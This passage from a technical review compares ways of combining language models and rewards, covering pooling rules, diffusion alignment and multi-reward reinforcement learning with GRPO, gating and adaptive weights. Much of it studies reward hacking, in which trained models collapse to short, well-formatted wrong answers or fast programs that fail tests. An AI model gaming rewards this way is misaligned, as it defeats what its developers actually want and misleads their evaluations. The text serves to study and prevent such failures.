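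If all m models have a mean of 1, a variance of σ² and a correlation of η with each other, the accuracy is

Φ( √( m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This contains the same effective number of judges as the formula in the previous section. With σ = 1, one model is right 84% of the time. Four independent models together reach 98%, but four with a correlation of 0.5 reach only 90%, and no number of them can exceed 92%.

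Under the general formula, a model that is usually right can also get a negative weight. Suppose two models both have a mean of 1, the second has twice the standard deviation of the first, and their correlation is 0.8. The best weights are then in the ratio 4 to −1. The second model adds little information of its own, but it tends to make larger versions of the first model's errors, so subtracting a fraction of its score cancels part of those errors. Accuracy rises from 84% with the first model alone to 87% with both.

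These weights are fragile because they depend on accurate estimates of the correlations. When Wang and colleagues used this formula to compute weights for GSM8K, they got 76.2% with answers generated by Qwen3, close to the calibrated 76.9%. With Gemma they got 43.4%, slightly worse than a single answer. The estimated covariance matrix for Gemma was nearly impossible to invert reliably.

### An exact result for images

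Image generators offer a case in which multiplying step by step is exactly optimal, but for a different objective. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, drawing the next version of the image from a normal distribution. A weighted product of normal distributions is also normal, so there is no difficult sum to compute. Its variance and mean are

σ² = 1 / (w₁/σ₁² + … + wₙ/σₙ²)

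μ = σ² (w₁μ₁/σ₁² + … + wₙμₙ/σₙ²)

The combined mean lies closer to the means of the models with smaller variances. For example, if two equally weighted models have means of 0 and 2 and variances of 1 and 4, the combined mean is 0.4.

*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) proves that this is the optimal policy for a weighted sum of rewards if each step is scored separately during training. A step's value is the expected reward if the original, unaligned model completes the remaining steps. Because that model is the same for every objective, the values for the separate rewards add up exactly to the value for their sum. This avoids the overestimate that comes from averaging separately trained Q-functions.

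The drawback is that the objective doesn't account for what the combined system will do in later steps. In the dosing example, such a method would still treat "Take" as a good start if the original model usually finishes it well. The theorem therefore removes the approximation by changing the goal, and doesn't show that multiplying at each step gives the product of the distributions over finished images.

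Zhang and colleagues combined two versions of Stable Diffusion during generation, one aligned to a reward for matching the prompt and the other to a reward for beauty. With equal weights, the combination scored 0.61 on prompt matching and 0.26 on beauty. Averaging the two models' parameters scored 0.38 and 0.04, and the original model scored 0.22 and −0.15. The combination took 10 seconds per image, twice as long as a single model. Two methods that use the reward models during generation took over 120 seconds and did no better overall.

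### Multiplying against averaging

None of these experiments compares the geometric pool with the linear pool. Few studies do, although the usual way to combine language models is to average their next-token probabilities, according to *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026).

In the broadest comparison, Chan and colleagues tested a family of power means on several text-generation tasks, combining either different models or different prompts for one model. Rules that favour agreement, such as the product, consistently beat averaging the probabilities token by token.

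Other comparisons between multiplying and averaging are closer. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) combines one model's predictions under two prompts to keep its answers faithful to retrieved documents. The geometric pool scored better on measures of factual accuracy and citation, but by so little that the paper still considers averaging a reasonable choice. *Information from coincidences* (2026) tested GPT-2 on facts such as capital cities and chemical symbols, wording each question in three ways and pooling the three predictions. Multiplying gave the right answer more probability than averaging on two of the five tasks and less on another two, and the fifth was too close to call. On capital cities, one wording worked much better than the others. Averaging kept much of the probability that this wording gave the right answer, while the two weaker wordings reduced it more in the equally weighted product.

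Multiplication can also fail badly for technical reasons. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) combined two small models with different vocabularies. A common shortcut gives a token zero probability in any model whose vocabulary lacks it. With this shortcut, averaging solved 35% of GSM8K problems, about as many as the better model alone, but multiplying solved only 2.6%, because a zero from either model makes the product zero. Properly converting both models to a shared vocabulary raised the result for multiplying to 39%. With the same conversion, multiplying still did worse than the better model alone on a harder set of mathematics problems, at 9.7% against 13.1%.

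In most of these comparisons, the models are all meant to give the same correct answer, so the results are evidence about pooling beliefs. They provide much less evidence about combining models with different objectives, such as helpfulness and safety. Shi and colleagues did combine conflicting objectives, but they compared their method with parameter averaging and retraining, not with a linear pool.

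## Evidence from training on several rewards

Pooling during generation needs a separately trained model for each reward. Developers more often train one policy on all the rewards at once. Liu and colleagues report in *GDPO* that most such projects add the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) also lists constraints and separate normalisation of each reward among current methods. Some released systems use gates, as Llama 2 did.

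Training a policy on a sum of rewards can fail in two ways, both of which occur in the experiments. The sum may rank the wrong response highest, in which case better training makes the result worse. Or the sum may rank responses sensibly, but the policy may still end up far from the best response because it learns only from responses it happens to write.

### When the total rises and accuracy falls

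Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, format and staying within a length budget, each between 0 and 1. The first two came from the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Between steps 35 and 40 of a run with equal weights, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, because the model had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers.

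Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking. Each reward measured what it was supposed to measure, whereas in ordinary reward hacking a reward scores some responses incorrectly. But when the rewards are combined, a short, well-formatted wrong answer scores 2, while a correct answer that breaks the other two rules scores 1. Once almost every answer in a group is short and wrong, GRPO has few correct answers to reinforce, so the policy has trouble returning to them.

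Training on the summed rewards lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%. Its accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, fell from 26.0% to 6.8%. But training on the same sum raised the average accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%.

The Qwen run with equal weights also scored poorly on the sum it was trained to maximize. Yuan and colleagues tried an older method that shifts weight towards whichever reward has recently improved most. It reached 51.2% accuracy and averaged 80.7 out of 100 over the three rewards, against 75.4 for equal weights. If training on the equally weighted sum had found the best policy for that sum, no other method could have had a higher average, so the run's poor result was at least partly a failure to learn.

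Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested whether combining rewards caused accuracy to fall. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy, conciseness and clarity, first separately and then on their sum. Accuracy ended at 0.535 when it was the only objective and at 0.359 when it was one of three. It fell from its peak by 0.059 when trained alone and by 0.141 when trained as part of the sum, so the instability seen with a single reward explains less than half of the larger drop.

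The main study compared ten combining methods on three small models. A run counted as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than noise and by more than 15% of its range while another improved. Of the 30 runs on mathematics problems, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell each time. The starting model mattered at least as much as the combining method, since 18 of those 19 runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum showed interference.

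Similar failures occurred on other tasks. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to write summaries, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and the share of the source's content they covered fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

### Which way an objective will move

Lu and Jiang also derive a condition for when an objective will rise. If s is the combined score and η is the size of a small step of KL-penalised training, the step changes the average of any single reward r by approximately

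η Cov(r, s)

with the covariance taken over the policy's current responses. A reward rises if responses with a high total tend to do well on it.

For a weighted sum, this covariance is the weighted sum of r's covariances with each reward, including r itself. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, half are short and half are well formatted, and no correct answer is either short or well formatted. Accuracy's covariance with itself is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and its covariance with each of the other two rewards is −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05. The total is −0.01, so training on the equally weighted sum lowers accuracy from the first step.

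The condition covers only one small step, and it didn't predict the main result. On the mathematics problems, accuracy's covariance with the total was almost never negative on any prompt, but accuracy still fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang concede this and suggest that the way each model's parameters affect its outputs explains the rest, which would fit the large differences between models.

### A theorem about easy rewards

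Li and colleagues study the first kind of failure, in which the total itself favours the wrong behaviour. Their model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity. Each is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions:

- A null action earns nothing.
- An easy action always earns the auxiliary reward, and earns the primary one as well with probability η.
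- A hard action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing if it fails.

The theorem covers any combining rule that treats the two rewards alike, never lowers the combined score when a reward rises, and scores one satisfied reward above none. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update under any such rule drives the probability of the easy action to 1, whatever the starting policy.

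This happens because the easy action has the higher expected total. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, under a plain sum, the easy action earns 1.10 on average and the hard action earns 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.01. The difference is only 0.09, but training keeps reinforcing the easy action, so the policy ends up with an action that is correct 10% of the time instead of one that is correct 91% of the time.

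The theorem concerns the limit of endless training. In that example, a policy that starts with 45% of its probability on the hard action and 5% on the easy one takes about 10,000 updates to put 99% on the easy one, and the hard action's probability rises at first. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty, which would stop the policy from moving all its probability to one action. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a weak penalty didn't prevent the collapse, while a strong one prevented most of the learning.

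The theorem covers only rules that score a response satisfying one reward above a response satisfying none. It does not cover a strict conjunction, such as the minimum of two 0/1 rewards, or a geometric mean without a floor, because both give zero to a response that satisfies only one reward. But a geometric mean with a floor of 0.0001, like the one in the shopping-page system described earlier, scores 0.0001 when both rewards fail and 0.01 when one succeeds, so the theorem applies. In a group where no response satisfies both rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this small gap count as much as a gap between 0 and 1 would.

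Under GRPO, Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid rule also behaves like a plain sum when the rewards are 0 or 1. Li and colleagues used a version that gives about −4.25 when both rewards are 0, −2.25 when one is 1 and −0.25 when both are 1. These values are evenly spaced, like the 0, 1 and 2 of a plain sum, and GRPO removes differences in shift and scale, so the two rules produce identical advantages (the amounts by which GRPO reinforces or discourages each response). The rule differs from a sum only on graded scores, where it can distinguish a narrow pass from a comfortable one.

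### The collapse in real models

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and another for answers under 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the chance of solving a problem at least once in four attempts:

| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
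| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Sum of separately normalised rewards | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

Nine tokens are only enough for a guess in the required answer box. Yet this run's average brevity and accuracy scores added up to 1.21, compared with 1.14 for the gated model. As in the theorem, training on the sum led to the behavior that the sum rewards.

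Here the developers cut every answer off at 512 tokens, a harsh limit given that the untrained model's answers averaged 497. The cutoff probably explains much of that model's low pass@4 of 0.076. Programming gives a cleaner test because answers could run to 4,096 tokens. The auxiliary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Training Qwen3-4B on the sum of the two rewards lowered pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.350, as the model learned to write fast programs that failed the tests. Training on correctness alone raised it to 0.593, and gating raised it to 0.595.

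A larger model helped with the brevity reward but not with a faulty one. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, training for correctness alone gave 70.8% accuracy, gating 66.3% and the sum 57.9%. Li and colleagues also tried an auxiliary reward for negative final answers, although only about 5% of the true answers were negative. Accuracy with the sum was close to that of correctness-only training for most of the run and then fell to 4.4%, so a developer who stopped earlier would not have seen the problem.

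### Changing the weights

Equal weights were arguably a poor choice. In Li and colleagues' model, a learner that followed the exact gradient of the expected reward would choose the hard action whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ, the success rate of serious attempts. A ratio of 0.8 is low enough for a problem with a 90% success rate, but the ratio has to be below 0.05 if the rate is 5%.

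Under GRPO, even a very small weight on an easy reward may not stop the policy from favouring it. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a hard problem, all of them wrong, and two are short. If the weight on brevity is 1, the short answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the weight is 0.01, the advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that has shrunk by the same factor. Hard problems produce many groups like this, with no correct answers. In Li and colleagues' calculations for ρ = 0.3, a policy that started out favouring the easy action ended up choosing it at every weight they tried, down to a thousandth of the primary weight.

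In training, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the collapse into negative answers on Qwen3-4B but not on Qwen3-1.7B. On the smaller model, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 led to almost 100% negative answers, though lower weights delayed the collapse.

Yuan and colleagues adjust the weights during training instead. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, sets the weight of reward i in proportion to

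softplus(k(m̄ − mᵢ)) × (1 + σᵢ/mᵢ) × softplus(−k′Δᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the reward's recent average, m̄ is the mean of these averages across the rewards, σᵢ is the reward's spread and Δᵢ is its latest change. Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), is a smooth version of "z if positive, otherwise zero". A reward therefore gains weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. If accuracy averages 0.2 while format and length each average 0.9, the first factor alone gives accuracy 82% of the weight at the default k of 5.

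On Qwen3-4B, replacing fixed weights with adaptive ones raised final accuracy from 37.5% to 60.7%, compared with 55.9% for the untrained model. It also lowered the average of the three rewards from 75.4 to 66.8, because the longer answers broke the format and length rules more often. Anyone who valued the three rewards equally would therefore prefer the fixed weights. On questions that required cited sources, adaptive weights did better on both objectives. With Llama-3.1-8B, correctness rose from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. On open-ended chat, where scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise together, the gain was about half a point.

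These tests used only sound rewards. The formula gives more weight to a reward that lags, whether it lags because it is difficult to earn or because it is wrong. At the start of Li and colleagues' runs on Qwen3-1.7B, 6.8% of answers were correct and 0.7% were negative. At those rates, with the default settings, the formula would give the faulty reward for negative answers about 77% of the weight.

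Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever the covariance between its reward and the policy update falls below a target. At the highest target they tried, accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 0.435 instead of 0.358, and conciseness at 0.859 instead of 0.959. By the end of training, accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so a developer who cared mostly about accuracy might get a similar result by giving it a high weight from the start. COVER didn't prevent the collapse of the summaries, which happened too quickly for the weights to adjust.

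### Trust-anchored gating

Li and colleagues' remedy is to give no credit for the auxiliary reward unless the primary one succeeds. With one auxiliary reward, trust-anchored gating uses

R = R_P (1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ)

where R_P is the primary reward, R_A is the auxiliary one and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a long correct one scores 0.5 and a short correct one scores 1.

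In their second theorem, which uses the same three-action model, GRPO's average update now drives the probability of the hard action to 1 from any starting policy, as long as η is below 1 and both ρ and λ are positive. A response that earns only the auxiliary reward has the lowest possible score, so it never gets a positive advantage. In the earlier example with λ = 1, the easy action's expected score is 0.10 and the hard action's is 0.505. A small ρ slows the process but doesn't reverse it.

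Gating kept most of the accuracy of correctness-only training and shortened the answers by 44%. The exact value of λ mattered little. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4.

With λ = 1, the gate gives the same advantages under GRPO as an earlier conditioned reward tested by Liu and colleagues, which scores the same three cases 0, 1 and 2. Their results were more modest. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, with a length limit of 4,000 tokens, conditioning raised AIME accuracy under GRPO from 50.2% to 53.3%, while accuracy on the other four benchmarks stayed level or fell by about a point. The plain sum had not collapsed there, so the gate had less to fix. A limit of 4,000 tokens leaves room for proper reasoning, whereas a weak model limited to 200 tokens can do little except guess.

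Besides the theorems, Li and colleagues contribute a procedure for choosing which reward should control the gate. They train a copy of the model briefly on each reward alone and measure how far each copy moves from the original, using the KL divergence per token averaged over the copy's own responses. The reward that moves the model least becomes the anchor. The idea is that the original model very rarely takes shortcuts, such as writing a program that exits at once, so a reward that encourages them moves the model a long way. Correctness became the anchor in every setting, usually by a wide margin.

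Dividing by the number of tokens may account for part of that margin. On Qwen3-1.7B, the brevity copy diverged by 3.47 per token and the correctness copy by 0.29. If the brevity copy's answers had about 9 tokens and the correctness copy's about 300, the divergence per response would be about 31 for brevity and 87 for correctness, which reverses the order. Developers who already know that correctness is the goal don't need the procedure, and those who don't know would be relying on a test that has so far been tried only with artificial auxiliary rewards.

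### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to GRPO's normalisation. Suppose a policy writes a group of two responses to each prompt, and each response can earn one point from each of two rewards. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so both groups get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. A response that satisfies both rewards therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that satisfies only one.

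The paper's method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. The group with totals of 0 and 1 still gets advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, but the group with 0 and 2 gets −1.41 and 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

With equal weights, GDPO does not separate three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, as a step in Li and colleagues' proofs shows. This contradicts Liu and colleagues, who say that GDPO also separates responses whose totals are equal, such as these three.

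A larger group shows what separate normalisation can and can't do. Suppose that of eight answers, one is correct but long, five are short but wrong, and two are long and wrong:

| Answer | Number | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1 | 0.58 | 1.35 |
| Wrong, short | 5 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Wrong, long | 2 | −1.73 | −1.67 |

Separate normalisation gives more weight to the rarer success, so the correct answer gets more than three times the advantage of a short wrong one. But the five short wrong answers have a combined advantage of 1.98. If they count as one kind of behaviour in the policy update, the policy still moves further towards short wrong answers than towards the correct one.

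GDPO brought moderate gains in the experiments. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and GRPO 30.2%, and 80.7% of GDPO's responses had the right format, compared with 76.3% of GRPO's. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as some recent systems do, gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted responses.

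The mathematics experiments used two rewards, one for correct answers and one for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 29.4% of AIME problems after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. Before this training, it solved 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the limit, compared with 6.5% after GDPO. On AIME, two larger models scored two to three points higher with GDPO than with GRPO, but lower with either method than before training. On the other benchmarks for those models, the differences were small and in both directions.

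Combining GDPO with the conditioned reward worked better than either change alone. With both, DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 57.7% of AIME problems, up from 55.4% before training, and the share of its answers over the limit fell from 85.6% to 12.3%.

Adding a reward doesn't always worsen performance on the others. For programming tasks, Liu and colleagues added a third reward, for code that runs without errors. Under GRPO, this cut the error rate on one benchmark from 14.1% to 3.9%, and the share of tests passed rose from 63.2% to 65.6%. Code that crashes also fails its tests, so the rewards for running without errors and for passing tests mostly favor the same code.

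Li and colleagues found that separate normalisation did not prevent a collapse in either mathematics or programming. They tested a related method, MO-GRPO, which lacks GDPO's final step. Their first theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because its advantages depend on which reward a response earned as well as on the total. In their calculations with groups of eight and ρ = 0.9, MO-GRPO moves to the easy action when η is below about 0.18. Above that, the outcome depends on the starting policy.

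Yuan and colleagues tested GDPO itself and got a more favourable result. With the three rewards equally weighted, Qwen3-4B ended at 52.5% accuracy under GDPO, compared with 37.5% under GRPO. They also tested PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a separate model and doesn't normalise within groups of answers to one prompt. PPO reached 54.3% with the same equally weighted sum, so much of the damage in their GRPO run came from the training algorithm. Li and colleagues' much tighter length limit probably also contributed to the different findings about separate normalisation.

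### Do conjunctive rules help?

The minimum did no better than the sum in Li and colleagues' brevity test, although their theorem doesn't cover it. The minimum of two 0/1 rewards is 1 exactly when an answer is both correct and short, so it directly rewards the quantity in the last column of their table. Yet training on the minimum reached only 0.205 on that measure, compared with 0.332 for gating. A long correct answer earns nothing under the minimum, so the policy could learn only from short guesses that happened to be correct and got no reward for first learning to solve the problems at length.

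A constraint failed for a related reason. Li and colleagues required at least half of the answers to be short, and enforced this with a multiplier that dropped to zero once the policy met the requirement. From then on the policy trained on correctness alone, but it never recovered and was still writing nine-token guesses at the end. This is weak evidence about constraints in general, because the constraint was on brevity, the easy objective. A minimum standard for correctness might have worked better.

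Lu and Jiang also tested smooth Tchebycheff, which gives most weight to the objective furthest from its target. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its accuracy ended at 0.44, higher than the weighted sum's but at least 0.10 below its own peak. Its answers were also three to four times as long as COVER's. On Qwen3-1.7B, it avoided interference, as did most of the other methods.

Wang and colleagues ran an earlier test in 2024 on an actual conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained two small reward models on human comparisons, then aligned PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, using either their log-sigmoid rule or a weighted sum to combine the rewards. A response succeeded if it beat the starting model's median response on both qualities, as scored by a larger reward model that the policy never trained on. They tried nine weights for the weighted sum and reported the best.

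The log-sigmoid rule did better than the weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. When the policy moved far from that model, the weighted sum's success rate fell as the policy exploited the reward models, while the log-sigmoid rule was much less affected. In separate tests with one reward at a time, policies trained on raw rewards increasingly wrote lists or told users to see a professional, and the log-sigmoid transformation made both less common.

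The rule also did better when the researchers did no training and picked the best of up to 191 responses. Selection can't get stuck as training can, so at least some of the advantage came from how the rule ranks responses. However, the measure of success suits the rule, since a response that is slightly below the median on one count fails even if it is excellent on the other. The larger reward model had also learned from the same human comparisons as the small ones, so it may share their mistakes.

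In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the geometric mean by training Qwen2.5-3B to balance a user's welfare, U, against the model provider's, L. U combined answer quality with penalties for length and delay. L combined answer quality with length and a score for following a set reasoning format. The reward was √(UL), which economists call a Cobb-Douglas form, and the main alternative was the plain average of U and L.

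The model trained on the geometric mean scored higher on answer quality than the model trained on the average in all four main test sets. In mathematics it scored 0.498 against 0.419. The largest gap, 0.980 against 0.609, was on a set of harmful and harmless requests, where a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the responses. When the judge classified the responses by what they did, such as offering a safe alternative to a harmful request, the figures were closer, at 97.3% and 94.3%. The main measure, "social welfare", is the same √(UL) that the geometric-mean model was trained on. A study with human raters left out the model trained on the average.

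The reported scores for U and L allow a fairer comparison. In mathematics, the model trained on the geometric mean scored 0.417 for U and 0.611 for L, an average of 0.514. The model trained on the average scored 0.292 and 0.626, an average of 0.459. The first model also has the higher average on the other three main test sets. A policy that maximised the average would score at least as high on it as any other policy, so the result can't simply reflect a difference in what the two rules reward. The geometric mean may have been easier to learn from, perhaps because it gives more reinforcement to whichever welfare is lower. Chance differences between training runs could also explain some of the gap.

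### How far the results carry

The studies differ in how hard they tried to make the sum work, and in what they counted as success:

| Study | Models trained | Weights tried for the sum | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | PaLM 2-XXS | Nine, best reported | Good on both qualities, according to a larger reward model |
| Zhu and colleagues | 3B | Equal only | √(UL), and quality scores mostly from a model judge |
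| Liu and colleagues | 1.5B to 7B | Equal, and four on one model | Checked answers, tool calls and tests, and length |
| Yuan and colleagues | 4B to 8B | Equal, and 2:1:1 on mathematics | Checked answers, citation scores and reward-model scores |
| Li and colleagues | 1.7B to 30B | Equal and 9:1, with more on one task | Checked answers and tests |
| Lu and Jiang | 1.5B to 8B | Equal, and others on one task | The separate rewards on new prompts |

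Only Wang and colleagues tuned the sum's weights for the final measure in every comparison with their rule. Yuan and colleagues' gains look smaller against a fixed sum that gives accuracy more weight. Doubling that weight raised the sum's result from 37.5% to 45.9%, and they did not try a heavier one. They also did not compare their rule with training on accuracy alone, which was the strongest baseline in Li and colleagues' mathematics tests with a brevity reward.

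All of these models are small by current standards, and a model that solves most of its training problems would gain less from guessing. In Li and colleagues' theorem, it would have a higher ρ, which narrows the easy action's lead but doesn't remove it.

The judges are most reliable in tests where the answers can be checked, but those tests also have the simplest goal, with correctness as the true objective and brevity or speed as a bonus. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for cases with several primary objectives. Combining helpfulness and safety is one such case, which is the main subject of Wang and colleagues' experiment and a smaller part of the tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Lu and Jiang.

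Gating helpfulness on safety would not settle how to trade one against the other. Under such a gate, a refusal, which is safe but unhelpful, scores 1/(1 + λ), while a helpful answer scores 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. A helpful answer that is safe with probability q has an expected score of q, so training favours it over refusing whenever q is above 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, that includes answers that are dangerous 49% of the time. A dangerous answer earns no credit but also no penalty, which is harmless when the failure is a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. For safety, developers would also need a negative score for dangerous answers, like the one in Qwen3Guard's reward, and the size of that score would again determine how much risk training accepts in exchange for helpfulness.
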